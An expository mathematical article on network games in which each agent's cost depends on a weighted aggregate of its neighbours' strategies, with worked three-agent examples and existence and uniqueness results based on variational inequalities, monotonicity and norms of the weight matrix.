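# Equilibria of network games in which costs depend on a weighted aggregate of neighbours' strategies

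## The model: agents, weighted links and the neighbours' aggregate

A network game is a mathematical model of agents (people, firms or machines) whose choices affect one another through a fixed set of links. Each agent picks a strategy, such as an amount of money to give, a number of hours to study or an opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent's cost depends on its own strategy and on the strategies of the agents linked to it. Economists use these games to study neighbourhood public goods, peer effects at school, crime and competition between firms. Control engineers use them to study traffic, electricity demand and the spread of opinions. Most of the theory concerns equilibrium, a state in which no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy. Theorists want to know when an equilibrium exists, when there is only one, and whether the conditions for this still hold in networks with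 thousands of agents.

In *A variational inequality framework for network games*, Parise and Ozdaglar (2017) set out a version of the model general enough to cover most of the others. Each agent i, out of N agents, chooses a strategy x_i from the set X_i of strategies available to it. Usually x_i is a single nonnegative number, but it can also be a list of numbers. In one of their examples, each agent decides how much effort to put into two activities, such as crime and education, under a limit on the total.

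The weight matrix G records the links, with one row and one column per agent. Its entry G_ij is the influence of agent j on agent i. Weights are never negative, and a weight of zero means no link. The diagonal entries G_ii are zero because no agent is its own neighbour. Influence need not be mutual. If every other agent copies a trend-setter who copies nobody, the trend-setter's row is all zeros, while its column is positive everywhere except on the diagonal.

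Agent i feels the others' strategies only through a weighted sum, the neighbour aggregate:

z_i = G_i1 x_1 + G_i2 x_2 + … + G_iN x_N

Its cost is J_i(x_i, z_i). This is a real restriction. If one neighbour does a unit more and another neighbour of equal weight does a unit less, agent i's cost stays the same, so the model cannot describe someone who cares which friend did the work. (Economists usually write down a payoff to maximise; that is a cost with the sign reversed.)

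The best response of agent i is the strategy in X_i that minimizes J_i for a given z_i. Because G_ii = 0, the agent's own strategy does not affect z_i, so it can treat z_i as fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each agent, in which every agent plays a best response to the aggregate of the others' strategies. All agents choose at the same time and cannot change the links in the network. Some games of this kind have no equilibrium, depending on the costs and the strategy sets.

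### The linear-quadratic game

One standard example carries most of the intuition. In the linear-quadratic game the cost is

J_i = x_i²/2 + (K_i z_i − a_i) x_i, with x_i ≥ 0.

The squared term makes each further unit of effort add more to the cost than the last. The number a_i is the agent's private benefit per unit of effort, and K_i sets how strongly the neighbours' aggregate z_i affects the agent's cost. The derivative of the cost with respect to x_i is x_i + K_i z_i − a_i. The cost is lowest where this derivative is zero, so the best response is a_i − K_i z_i, or zero if that number is negative. An agent without neighbours plays a_i.

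When its neighbours do more, the agent does less if K_i is positive (strategies are *substitutes*) and more if K_i is negative (strategies are *complements*).

The first case is a local public good, such as farmers trying out a new seed when each can see the results in neighbouring fields. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, write the payoff as a benefit b_i(x_i + δz_i) minus a constant cost per unit of x_i. The benefit rises at a decreasing rate with the amount of experimentation the farmer can observe, and δ measures how well a neighbour's trial replaces the farmer's own. At some level a_i of observable experimentation, the benefit of one more trial equals its cost. The neighbours supply δz_i, so the farmer supplies the remaining a_i − δz_i, or nothing if the neighbours supply enough. This is the linear-quadratic best response with K_i = δ, although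 the payoff itself need not be quadratic. Bramoullé and colleagues cite evidence that Indian farmers free-rode on their neighbours in this way when new seeds arrived during the Green Revolution.

The second case is effort among friends. Suppose each hour that a pupil's friends study adds 0.4 to the return on an hour of the pupil's own study. The best response becomes a_i + 0.4z_i, which is the same formula with K_i = −0.4. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, treat the public good and the peer effect as the same game with the sign of one parameter changed. They also put an upper limit on strategies, because a day has only twenty-four hours. With complements this limit can matter a great deal, because without it agents may keep raising each other's effort indefinitely.

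Many situations fit neither case. Parise and Ozdaglar describe a race in which each competitor's best response is a + γz_i(b − z_i), capped at b, where z_i is the average effort of the rivals. Competitors work harder as their rivals do until that average reaches b/2, then become discouraged and reduce their effort as it rises further. The same agent therefore treats effort as a complement at low levels and as a substitute at high ones.

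### Three agents in a line

Take three agents in a row, with agent 2 in the middle. Each link has weight 1 in both directions, so the weight matrix is

```
0  1  0
1  0  1
0  1  0
```

and the aggregates are z_1 = x_2, z_2 = x_1 + x_3 and z_3 = x_2. Let every a_i be 1 and every K_i be 0.4, so that strategies are substitutes. In equilibrium three equations hold at once:

- x_1 = 1 − 0.4x_2
- x_2 = 1 − 0.4(x_1 + x_3)
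- x_3 = 1 − 0.4x_2

The first and last equations give x_3 = x_1, so the second becomes x_2 = 1 − 0.8x_1. Substituting this into the first equation gives x_1 = 0.6 + 0.32x_1, so x_1 = 0.6/0.68, about 0.88. The middle agent plays x_2 = 0.2/0.68, about 0.29, and the equilibrium is about (0.88, 0.29, 0.88).

With K = −0.4, the same algebra gives 1.4/0.68 for the end agents and 1.8/0.68 for the middle agent, so the equilibrium is about (2.06, 2.65, 2.06).

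The middle agent does the least with substitutes and the most with complements because it is the only one with two neighbours. If every agent played 1, the neighbours' aggregate would be 1 for each end agent and 2 for the middle agent. With substitutes, the middle agent responds to this larger aggregate by cutting back the most. The end agents then do more, which leads the middle agent to do even less. With complements, the middle agent responds by doing the most, which leads the end agents to do more, and their increases raise the middle agent's action further.

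All three agents start at 1, and in each round they reply to the strategies of the previous round. With complements, the strategies rise to (1.4, 1.8, 1.4), then (1.72, 2.12, 1.72), then (1.85, 2.38, 1.85), and continue towards the equilibrium. With substitutes, they alternately fall below the equilibrium and rise above it, moving to (0.6, 0.2, 0.6), then (0.92, 0.52, 0.92), then (0.79, 0.26, 0.79).

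The rule that strategies cannot be negative starts to matter at K = 0.5. At K = 0.6, solving the three equations gives the middle agent a strategy of −0.71, which the rule forbids. The actual equilibrium is (1, 0, 1), in which the end agents act as if they were alone and the middle agent relies entirely on their efforts. Bramoullé and colleagues show that this is the only equilibrium for every K from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1. When no agent is at the edge of its strategy set, the equations have the solution x = (I + KG)⁻¹a, where I is the identity matrix. This formula fails once an agent reaches the edge.

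The best responses and the equilibrium are not enough to determine which agents are better off. Both are identical in the farming example and the linear-quadratic game with K = 0.4, but the middle agent is best off in the first and worst off in the second. In the farming example, all three farmers end up with the same total, x_i + 0.4z_i = 1, and the middle farmer pays for a third as many trials as the others. In the linear-quadratic game, the neighbours' activity only raises an agent's cost. The equilibrium cost there is −x_i²/2, which is −0.39 for the ends and −0.04 for the middle.

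Suppose the middle agent responds to the average of its neighbours instead of their sum, so that each of its two incoming links has weight ½. Then all three agents play the same amount, 1/(1 + K), which is 0.71 with K = 0.4 and 1.67 with K = −0.4. The difference between the middle and end agents disappears because it came from the total weight on the middle agent's incoming links, not from its position. *Network Aggregative Games and Distributed Mean Field Control via Consensus Theory* (Parise, Grammatico and colleagues, 2015) requires each agent's incoming weights to add up to one, so the aggregate is always a weighted average. Many economic models use sums instead. Results for one convention do not carry over to the other without rescaling.

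### Eigenvalues and norms

Theorems about these games usually summarize G by a single number. Three such numbers recur, and the line is small enough to compute all three by hand.

Multiplying G by a list of strategies gives the list of aggregates. For a few special patterns of strategies, the aggregates form the same pattern again, only scaled up, down or reversed. Such a pattern is an eigenvector of G, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The line has three:

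- (1, √2, 1) produces the aggregates (√2, 2, √2), which are √2 times as large. All agents move together, and the eigenvalue is √2, about 1.41.
- (1, 0, −1) produces only zeros. One end goes up, the other goes down, and the middle agent feels no change. The eigenvalue is 0.
- (1, −√2, 1) produces (−√2, 2, −√2). The ends move against the middle, and the eigenvalue is −√2.

The negative entries stand for movements down from some starting level, since the strategies themselves cannot be negative.

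These patterns explain the two equilibria above. The private motives (1, 1, 1) combine 0.854 of the "together" pattern, in which all agents move together, with 0.146 of the "ends against middle" pattern. In equilibrium x + KGx = a, so feedback between agents divides each part by 1 + K times that pattern's eigenvalue. With K = 0.4 the divisors are 1.57 for "together" and 0.43 for "ends against middle". The first part shrinks to 0.545 and the second more than doubles, to 0.337. Adding the two patterns in these amounts gives 0.88 for the ends and 0.29 for the middle. With K = −0.4 the divisors swap, so the "together" part more than doubles, to 1.97, and the "ends against middle" part shrinks by a little over a third, to 0.09. Substitutes therefore amplify the pattern with the lowest eigenvalue, and complements amplify the pattern with the highest.

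The *lowest eigenvalue*, λmin(G), is −√2 for the line. Theorems use it only when G is symmetric, meaning that linked agents influence each other equally, because the eigenvalues may not be real otherwise.

The *spectral norm*, ‖G‖2, is the largest factor by which G can stretch a list of numbers, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. For a symmetric G without negative weights it equals the largest eigenvalue, so here it is √2 too.

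The *row-sum norm*, ‖G‖∞, is the largest row total of G, so computing it requires no eigenvalues. It is the greatest total weight on the links that affect any one agent. On the line it is 2, from the middle agent's row.

Small changes to the network affect the three measures differently. In the table, the triangle is the line with an extra link between its ends. In the one-way line, influence runs only from the middle agent to the ends.

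| Network | ‖G‖2 | ‖G‖∞ | λmin(G) | Equilibrium, K = 0.4 | Equilibrium, K = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.41 | 2 | −1.41 | 0.88, 0.29, 0.88 | 2.06, 2.65, 2.06 |
| Triangle | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.56 each | 5 each |
| One-way line | 1.41 | 1 | not used (G is not symmetric) | 0.6, 1, 0.6 | 1.4, 1, 1.4 |

One extra link raises the spectral norm from 1.41 to 2 and, with complements, raises total effort from 6.8 to 15. It also brings the lowest eigenvalue closer to zero. Bramoullé and colleagues find that a network amplifies substitution most when its agents split into two opposing groups, with every link running between the groups. Three agents who are all linked to each other cannot be split this way.

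The one-way line shows why a third measure is useful. For symmetric networks, the row-sum norm is at least as large as the spectral norm, which is at least as large as the absolute value of the lowest eigenvalue. This ordering can fail when influence runs in one direction. Parise and Ozdaglar introduced the row-sum norm with such networks in mind, where each agent is influenced by few others but some agents influence many.

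### Games with one common total

Network games are closely related to aggregative games, in which every agent faces the same total or average. Electricity pricing is a typical aggregative game. If the price in a given hour depends on total demand, that total is all a household needs to know about the others, and a coordinator could steer all the households by announcing a single figure. In a network game, the aggregate can differ between agents. On the line at K = 0.4, it is 0.29 for each end and 1.76 for the middle, so no single figure would give all three agents the information they need.

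As Parise and colleagues note, the ordinary aggregative game is the special case of the network game in which the network is fully connected with equal weights, so every agent responds to the population average. That average includes a small share of the agent's own strategy, so if G_ii is kept at zero, the cost function must include that share separately.

Two different models have nearly the same name. *Sensitivity analysis for network aggregative games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) uses "network aggregative game" for the model described here, in which the links determine whose strategies enter whose cost. In *Networked Aggregative Games with Linear Convergence* (Zhu, Zhang and You, 2021), every player's cost depends on the average action of all players. Players cannot observe this average, so they estimate it by exchanging figures with their neighbours, and the network is used only for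 this communication.

An example with three agents shows the difference. Let each agent's cost depend on the total effort of the other two, with K = 0.4 and a_i = 1. Everyone then plays 0.56, whether messages pass along a line or around a triangle, because the communication links affect only how the agents learn the average. In a network game, changing the line to a triangle moves the equilibrium from (0.88, 0.29, 0.88) to 0.56 each. A condition on "the network" can therefore mean different things in two papers with almost the same title. The quickest way to tell which kind of game a paper studies is to check whether the aggregate in the cost function carries the agent's own index, as z_i does.

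### Where the model came from

The linear-quadratic game on a network entered economics through the study of peer effects. Standard models had each person respond to the average of the group. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, let every pair of players have its own cross-effect, the amount by which one player's effort raises or lowers the return on the other's. They split the table of cross-effects into three parts: a term for each player's own rising costs, a substitution effect of the same size between all players, and a network of complementarities that differ from pair to pair. Leaving out the uniform substitution effect and rescaling gives the linear-quadratic game with K negative. In their model, a player's equilibrium effort is proportional to a measure of the player's centrality in the network. They used the model to work out which player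 a planner should remove to reduce total activity, such as crime, the most.

Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, studied the opposite case, in which neighbours' contributions are substitutes. They proved that every network has an equilibrium in which some people contribute and others free-ride. For some years the two lines of work seemed to have little in common, since one dealt with weak effects between neighbours and the other with contributions that fully replace a neighbour's (K = 1). In 2014, Bramoullé and colleagues connected the two by solving the game for every strength of effect in between.

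Control engineers reached the model differently, by extending methods for large populations that respond to one common average. Parise and colleagues, then at ETH Zurich, replaced that average with one for each agent's own neighbourhood. They kept the cost quadratic but let strategies be lists of numbers under constraints that differ from agent to agent. In one of their examples, strategies are opinions, and each agent's cost rises with its disagreement with its neighbours and with its distance from its initial opinion. A stubbornness parameter θ_i weights the second term. Without constraints, the best response is the neighbours' average times 1/(1 + θ_i) plus the initial opinion times θ_i/(1 + θ_i), so an agent with θ_i = 1 moves to the midpoint between its neighbours' average and its initial opinion. In the notation used here, K_i is −1/(1 + θ_i), which makes opinions complements. When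 agents repeatedly play this best response, the result is a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists had used since the 1990s without treating it as a game.

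## When an equilibrium exists: costs and strategy sets

In the linear-quadratic game, we can show that an equilibrium exists by solving a few equations and checking that no strategy is negative. There is no such formula for other costs, so a general theory must use the shape of the costs and of the strategy sets. It starts by restating the definition of an equilibrium.

### Equilibrium as a fixed point

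Collect all the best responses into a single function. Given a list of strategies x, compute each agent's aggregate z_i and then each agent's best response to it:

B(x) = (B_1(z_1), B_2(z_2), …, B_N(z_N))

This is the joint best response. On the three-agent line with K = 0.4 and a_i = 1, it turns (1, 1, 1) into (0.6, 0.2, 0.6) but leaves the equilibrium (0.88, 0.29, 0.88) unchanged. A point that a function leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. At a fixed point of B, every agent plays its best response to the others, so the fixed points of B are exactly the Nash equilibria. If an agent has several best responses, B_i(z_i) is the set of them, and the agent's strategy only has to belong to that set.

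### From one agent's marginal cost to a variational inequality

To compute B, one must first solve every agent's minimization problem. Marginal costs alone are enough if each cost is convex and differentiable in the agent's own strategy and each strategy set is closed and convex. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points.)

Hold z_i fixed and suppose that x_i* minimizes agent i's cost over X_i. Let y be any other strategy in X_i. Because X_i is convex, the agent can move a small fraction t of the way from x_i* towards y without leaving the set. Its cost cannot fall, since x_i* is the minimum. Dividing the change in cost by t and letting t shrink to zero gives

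F_i(x*)·(y − x_i*) ≥ 0 for every y in X_i,

where F_i is the agent's marginal cost with respect to its own strategy. If x_i* is a number strictly inside its limits, the agent can move both up and down, so F_i must be zero. At the lower limit the agent can only move up, and F_i may be positive.

The converse uses the convexity of the cost. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so J_i(y) is at least J_i(x_i*) + F_i(x*)·(y − x_i*). The last term is nonnegative, so no y has a lower cost than x_i*.

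Now put the marginal costs of all agents into one list, the game operator F = (F_1, …, F_N). Adding up the agents' inequalities gives

F(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every feasible x.

Finding such an x* is a variational inequality problem. Adding the inequalities loses no information, because if x differs from x* only in agent i's strategy, all the other terms vanish and agent i's condition remains. The Nash equilibria are therefore exactly the solutions of the variational inequality.

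The equilibrium (1, 0, 1) of the line at K = 0.6 illustrates this condition at the boundary of the strategy set. The marginal costs there are (0, 0.2, 0), so F(x*)·(x − x*) equals 0.2x_2, which is never negative. The middle agent would lower its cost by doing less, but it is already at zero.

Bramoullé and colleagues had instead found equilibria using a potential, a single function whose slope in each agent's strategy is that agent's marginal cost. Parise and Ozdaglar point out that an exact potential requires the influence between each pair of agents to be symmetric. In the linear-quadratic game this means K_i G_ij = K_j G_ji, which fails on the one-way line. The variational inequality does not require symmetry. *A Variational Approach to Network Games* (Melo, 2018) uses this inequality to analyse games without assuming a potential or quadratic payoffs, for example a market where each firm's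 price depends on its own and its neighbours' output.

### Existence on bounded convex sets

An equilibrium exists if every strategy set is nonempty, closed, bounded and convex, and every cost is continuous and is strictly convex in the agent's own strategy.

1. Each agent has a best response to every aggregate, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its minimum.
2. There is only one. If two different strategies both had the lowest cost, the point halfway between them would belong to the set and cost even less.
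3. The best response changes continuously with the aggregate. Take a sequence of aggregates that converges to z_i. The best responses lie in a bounded set, so some of them converge to a limit. Costs are continuous, so this limit is a best response to z_i, and step 2 leaves only one candidate.
4. The joint best response is thus a continuous function from the set of feasible lists into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every such function on a nonempty, closed, bounded and convex set has a fixed point.

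For a single strategy between 0 and 10, Brouwer's theorem is easy to picture. The graph of a continuous function from this interval to itself starts at or above the diagonal and ends at or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

If costs are convex but not strictly convex, an agent may have more than one best response. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to this case. It requires each set of best responses to be nonempty and convex, and it replaces continuity with a closed graph. This means that if a sequence of strategy profiles converges, and best responses to those profiles converge too, the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit profile. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium points in n-person games*, used this theorem to prove that equilibria exist in games where players randomize.

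Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, allowed each player's constraints to depend on what the others do, as when two farms draw on one well. The players' separate best responses may then not be jointly feasible. Zheng (2021), in *Game Theory*, gives the function used in the proof. Written for costs, it sums each agent's cost of switching to a new strategy v_i while all the others stay at x. The aim of the proof is to find an x for which no feasible v gives a smaller sum than v = x. At such an x no agent can gain by switching alone, because a profitable switch would reduce the sum.

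### Strategy sets without an upper limit

Take the line with K = −0.8 and a_i = 1, and let effort be any nonnegative number. The best responses are

- x_1 = x_3 = 1 + 0.8x_2
- x_2 = 1 + 0.8(x_1 + x_3)

Substituting the first line into the second gives x_2 = 2.6 + 1.28x_2. No nonnegative number satisfies this, since the right-hand side is larger than the left. The game therefore has no equilibrium, although every agent has exactly one best response to anything the others do. If the agents start at 1 and all best-respond simultaneously in each round, they move to (1.8, 2.6, 1.8), then (3.08, 3.88, 3.08), then (4.10, 5.93, 4.10), and their efforts grow without limit.

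If effort is capped at 10, the game has an equilibrium again, which is (9, 10, 9). The ends play 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9, and the middle agent plays 10 because its uncapped reply would be 15.4. The marginal costs are (0, −5.4, 0), so the middle agent would gain from doing more, but the cap prevents it.

The cap also determines the equilibrium, which is (81, 100, 81) when the cap is 100. If a modeller adds a cap only so that the theorem applies, the answer will depend mostly on that cap. In the study example, the result is meaningful because the twenty-four-hour day is a real constraint.

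The strategy set must include the limit. If effort must be strictly less than 10, there is again no equilibrium, because the middle agent can always gain by raising its effort a little closer to 10.

Unbounded strategy sets don't prevent an equilibrium from existing if the best responses stay bounded. When strategies are substitutes, an agent's best response is largest when its neighbours play their lowest strategies. On the line with K > 0, no agent i therefore plays more than a_i, so Brouwer's theorem applies on the box where each agent's strategy lies between 0 and a_i, and an equilibrium exists for every positive K. Parise and Ozdaglar use the same argument for nonlinear games of substitutes.

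*Networks of Many Public Goods with Non-Linear Best Replies* (Rébillé and Richefort, 2015) proves that an equilibrium exists when agents contribute to several public goods at once, with no upper limit on contributions. It assumes that the first unit given to any good is worth more than it costs, and that for very large contributions the marginal cost exceeds the marginal benefit. The second assumption keeps the best responses bounded. Strictly concave benefits and convex costs make them continuous, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. With quadratic benefits and costs, the paper finds that an equilibrium always exists.

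### Choices and costs that are not convex

Two neighbours each decide whether to buy a gadget (1) or not (0). The first wants to match the second, while the second wants to differ from the first. This is a linear-quadratic game in which agent 1 has K = −1 and a = 0, agent 2 has K = 1 and a = 1, and each strategy set is {0, 1}.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Agent 2 buys, to be different |
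| 0 | 1 | Agent 1 buys, to match |
| 1 | 1 | Agent 2 stops, to be different |
| 1 | 0 | Agent 1 stops, to match |

At least one agent always wants to switch, so the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. The costs are convex and the strategy sets are closed and bounded, so existence fails only because the sets leave out the values between 0 and 1. If both agents can choose any amount from 0 to 1, the best responses become x_1 = x_2 and x_2 = 1 − x_1, and (½, ½) is an equilibrium.

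Randomizing can also produce an equilibrium. If each agent buys with probability ½, neither can lower its expected cost by changing. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in randomized strategies for every game with finitely many players and choices, and Zheng sketches how to extend it to continuous payoffs on closed and bounded sets by approximating each set with finer and finer grids. But most network models are about amounts, and tossing a coin to choose between no study and a full day of study is not the same as studying for half a day.

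An equilibrium may not exist if a cost is not convex, even when the strategy sets are convex. For example, suppose the strategies are still between 0 and 1, but agent 2 has the cost −(x_2 − x_1)². Its best response is then 1 when x_1 is below ½ and 0 when x_1 is above ½. Agent 1 still copies agent 2. If agent 2 plays 1, so does agent 1, and agent 2 then prefers 0. If agent 2 plays 0, so does agent 1, and agent 2 then prefers 1. There is again no equilibrium.

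The variational inequality nevertheless has infinitely many solutions here. The marginal costs are x_1 − x_2 for agent 1 and 2(x_1 − x_2) for agent 2, and both are zero whenever the two strategies are equal. At each of these points, agent 2's cost is at its maximum. Arefizadeh and Nedić (2025), in *Existence of Solutions for Non-monotone Variational Inequalities and Implications for Games*, call any solution of the variational inequality a quasi-Nash equilibrium, whether or not the costs are convex. They also show that such a point is a true equilibrium if strategies are unconstrained and the square of each agent's marginal cost is at least a fixed multiple of the amount by which its cost exceeds the minimum. Under this condition, an agent's cost is at its minimum wherever its marginal cost is zero.

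An equilibrium may also fail to exist if an agent's cost is discontinuous in its neighbours' strategies. Suppose agent 1 receives a grant that makes an effort of 1 optimal as long as agent 2's effort is below ½. At ½ or above, the grant stops and agent 1's best effort is 0. If agent 2 copies agent 1, no equilibrium exists, even though both costs are convex in the agent's own strategy and both efforts lie between 0 and 1.

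### Existence and uniqueness together

With bounded convex strategy sets, an equilibrium exists but need not be unique. For example, suppose two agents copy each other (K = −1 and a_i = 0) and choose strategies between 0 and 10. Every pair of equal strategies is an equilibrium, even though each agent's cost is strictly convex in its own strategy. *Payoff-Based Approach to Learning Nash Equilibria in Convex Games* (2016) gives the same warning alongside its existence theorem.

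The variational inequality shows what more is necessary. Suppose x and y are both solutions. Then F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 and F(y)·(x − y) ≥ 0, and adding the two gives

(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≤ 0.

If the left-hand side is positive for every pair of different lists, there is at most one solution. This property is called strict monotonicity. The argument fails for the two copying agents because the left-hand side is zero whenever both change by the same amount.

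Rosen proved uniqueness under a somewhat more flexible condition, diagonal strict concavity, which multiplies each agent's term by a fixed positive weight before adding. With equal weights, it is strict monotonicity. Unequal weights can help prove uniqueness when one agent influences another more than the reverse. Suppose agent 1 responds to agent 2 with K = 3, and agent 2 responds to nobody. If their strategies change by d_1 and d_2, the unweighted sum is d_1² + 3d_1d_2 + d_2², which is −1 when d_1 = 1 and d_2 = −1. With a weight of 3 on agent 2, the sum becomes d_1² + 3d_1d_2 + 3d_2², which is positive for every nonzero change. In the unique equilibrium, agent 2 plays a_2 and agent 1 responds to it.

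Economists still use this two-part argument. *Equilibrium and Pricing in Consumer Networks with Nonlinear Utilities* (2026) first establishes that an equilibrium exists, then uses strict monotonicity to show that it is unique for any given prices.

On unbounded sets, strict monotonicity does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. For example, a lone agent with cost e^(−x) and x ≥ 0 has a marginal cost that always rises but never reaches zero, so more effort always lowers its cost. *Strong* monotonicity excludes this case by requiring a minimum rate of increase: (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) must be at least α‖x − y‖² for some fixed α > 0, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two lists.

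This keeps every solution within a known distance of any feasible list y. If x* is a solution, then F(x*)·(x* − y) ≤ 0, and strong monotonicity gives

α‖x* − y‖² ≤ −F(y)·(x* − y) ≤ ‖F(y)‖ ‖x* − y‖.

So x* is within ‖F(y)‖/α of y. If we cap all strategies well beyond that distance from y, the capped game has an equilibrium. This equilibrium cannot reach the cap, so it is also an equilibrium of the uncapped game.

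The line with K = −0.4 has α = 1 − 0.4√2, about 0.43. If y is zero effort by everyone, ‖F(y)‖ is √3, so the equilibrium must lie within 3.99 of zero. The equilibrium is (2.06, 2.65, 2.06), which is 3.94 away. With K = −0.8, the same calculation gives −0.13, and the argument fails because it needs a positive α. *Geometric Convergence of Gradient Play Algorithms for Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2018) relies on strong monotonicity because it guarantees a unique equilibrium on any closed convex set, whereas bounded sets without strong monotonicity guarantee only existence.

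### Three properties of the operator and the sets they need

Strong monotonicity is a condition on a sum over all agents, but a large positive term for one agent may be enough to rule out a second equilibrium, even if the other terms are negative. Parise and Ozdaglar therefore use three properties, listed here from strongest to weakest. Each must hold for every pair of feasible lists x and y, with a positive constant α or η that is the same for all pairs.

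- **Strong monotonicity:** the terms (F_i(x) − F_i(y))·(x_i − y_i), added over all agents, come to at least α‖x − y‖².
- **Uniform block P-property:** for at least one agent, that agent's term alone is at least η‖x − y‖².
- **Uniform P-property:** for at least one component of one agent's strategy, the change in marginal cost times the change in that component is at least η‖x − y‖².

The agent or component may differ from one pair of lists to another. Each property implies the next, because the largest of N terms is at least 1/N of their sum. When every strategy is a single number, the block property and the P-property are the same. The lopsided pair with K = 3 is not strongly monotone but has both weaker properties, with η = 1/17.

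The weaker the property, the more regular the strategy set has to be for the variational inequality to have exactly one solution:

| Property of F | Strategy set that guarantees one solution |
|---|---|
| Strong monotonicity | Any closed convex set |
| Uniform block P-property | A product of closed convex sets, one for each agent |
| Uniform P-property | A box, with separate limits on every component |

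The uniqueness argument explains why each property is matched with a particular kind of strategy set. Under strong monotonicity, the argument compares two complete solutions x and y, both of which are feasible. Under the block property, it replaces x_i with y_i for one agent at a time, and the result is certain to be feasible only if agent i's feasible strategies do not depend on the other agents' strategies. Under the P-property, it replaces only one component of an agent's strategy, so each component needs its own limits, independent of the other components.

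A budget constraint violates the last requirement. Suppose an agent divides at most ten hours between work and study. It can choose (6, 4) or (7, 3), but not (7, 4), which adds up to eleven hours. The strategy set is therefore a triangle rather than a box, so the third row of the table does not apply. The first two rows do, because the set is closed and convex and one agent's budget does not restrict another's. *Real and Complex Monotone Communication Games* (2012) uses a block-type condition for strategies with many components, in a game where each player chooses a power level for every channel.

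The result can fail without the restriction to boxes. Let two agents each choose amounts of activities A and B between 0 and 1. Each activity costs half the square of its amount. Agent 1's return on A rises by 3 for each unit of A that agent 2 does, and agent 2's return on B rises by 3 for each unit of B that agent 1 does. There are no other links or private benefits. The game's operator has the uniform P-property, and when each activity has its own limit, the only equilibrium is for both agents to do none of either activity. Agent 2 gains nothing from doing A, so agent 1 has no reason to do A either. The same holds for B with the roles reversed.

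If each agent must now divide exactly one unit between the two activities, the game has three equilibria, in which the agents' amounts of A are (0.5, 0), (0.8, 0.2) and (1, 0.5). The budget creates a feedback loop. More A by agent 2 leads agent 1 to do more A and hence less B, which lowers agent 2's return on B and leads agent 2 to do still more A.

Each of the three properties is sufficient for uniqueness, but none is necessary. Arefizadeh and Nedić give a game of two substitutes, with K_1 = 2, K_2 = 3 and no private benefits, that has none of the properties but whose only equilibrium is (0, 0). With private benefits a_1 = a_2 = 1, the same game has equilibria at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.2, 0.4). The private benefits do not affect whether the properties hold, because the properties involve only differences of F, in which the a_i cancel. So when one of the properties holds on a suitable set,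 there is exactly one equilibrium whatever the private benefits are. Whether a property holds depends on how strongly the agents respond to one another and on the weight matrix G.

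## Uniqueness when the network's influence is bounded

An agent's marginal cost depends on its own strategy and on its neighbours' strategies. If the first effect always outweighs the second by enough, the game has exactly one equilibrium. Parise and Ozdaglar turn this idea into two conditions, which differ in how they measure the size of the network. Neither condition depends on whether strategies are substitutes or complements.

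### Own curvature and cross effect

Suppose first that each strategy is a single number. Let D_i be the rate at which agent i's marginal cost rises with its own strategy, and let K_i be the rate at which it rises with the neighbour aggregate. Both rates may vary with the strategies. Agent j's strategy enters z_i with weight G_ij, so one more unit of x_j changes agent i's marginal cost by K_i G_ij. The table of all derivatives of F is

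∇F = D + KG,

where D and K are diagonal matrices with the D_i and K_i as entries.

Two numbers summarize the costs. The own curvature κ1 is the smallest value of D_i for any agent at any feasible strategies. The cross effect κ2 is the largest absolute value of K_i. In the linear-quadratic game, D_i is always 1, so κ1 = 1. Because κ2 uses the absolute value, it doesn't distinguish substitutes from complements, so K = 0.4 and K = −0.4 both give κ2 = 0.4.

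### The spectral-norm condition

If κ1 − κ2‖G‖2 > 0, then F is strongly monotone, so there is exactly one equilibrium on any closed convex strategy set.

For the proof, take two feasible lists x and y and write d for x − y. On the straight line from y to x, the total change in F is the average of ∇F along the line, multiplied by d. It is therefore enough to find a lower bound for the following quantity at every point of the line:

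d·(D + KG)d = Σ D_i d_i² + Σ K_i d_i (Gd)_i

1. The first sum is at least κ1‖d‖², because every D_i is at least κ1.
2. The second sum is at least −κ2 Σ |d_i| |(Gd)_i|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at least −κ2‖d‖ ‖Gd‖.
3. G stretches d by a factor of at most ‖G‖2, so the second sum is at least −κ2‖G‖2‖d‖².

Adding the two bounds gives

(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≥ (κ1 − κ2‖G‖2)‖x − y‖²,

which is strong monotonicity with α = κ1 − κ2‖G‖2.

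On the three-agent line, ‖G‖2 is √2, so the linear-quadratic game has exactly one equilibrium whenever |K| is below 0.707. This includes K = 0.6, where the middle agent does nothing. The proof doesn't require agents to be strictly inside their limits.

### The row-sum condition

If κ1 − κ2‖G‖∞ > 0, the joint best response B is a contraction, meaning it reduces the distance between any two lists of strategies by at least a fixed factor.

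The first step is to bound how far one agent's best response can move. Let b be agent i's best response to the aggregate z, and b′ its best response to z′. Write F_i(b, z) for its marginal cost. Since b is optimal at z and b′ is optimal at z′,

F_i(b, z)(b′ − b) ≥ 0 and F_i(b′, z′)(b − b′) ≥ 0.

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

(F_i(b′, z) − F_i(b, z))(b′ − b) ≤ (F_i(b′, z) − F_i(b′, z′))(b′ − b).

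On the left only the agent's own strategy changes, so the left side is at least κ1|b′ − b|². On the right only the aggregate changes, so the right side is at most κ2|z − z′| |b′ − b|. Hence

|b′ − b| ≤ (κ2/κ1)|z − z′|.

For the second step, suppose no agent's strategy differs by more than m between the lists x and y. Then agent i's aggregate differs by at most m times its row total in G, which is at most ‖G‖∞m. Agent i's best response therefore differs by at most (κ2‖G‖∞/κ1)m, and the condition makes the factor multiplying m less than 1.

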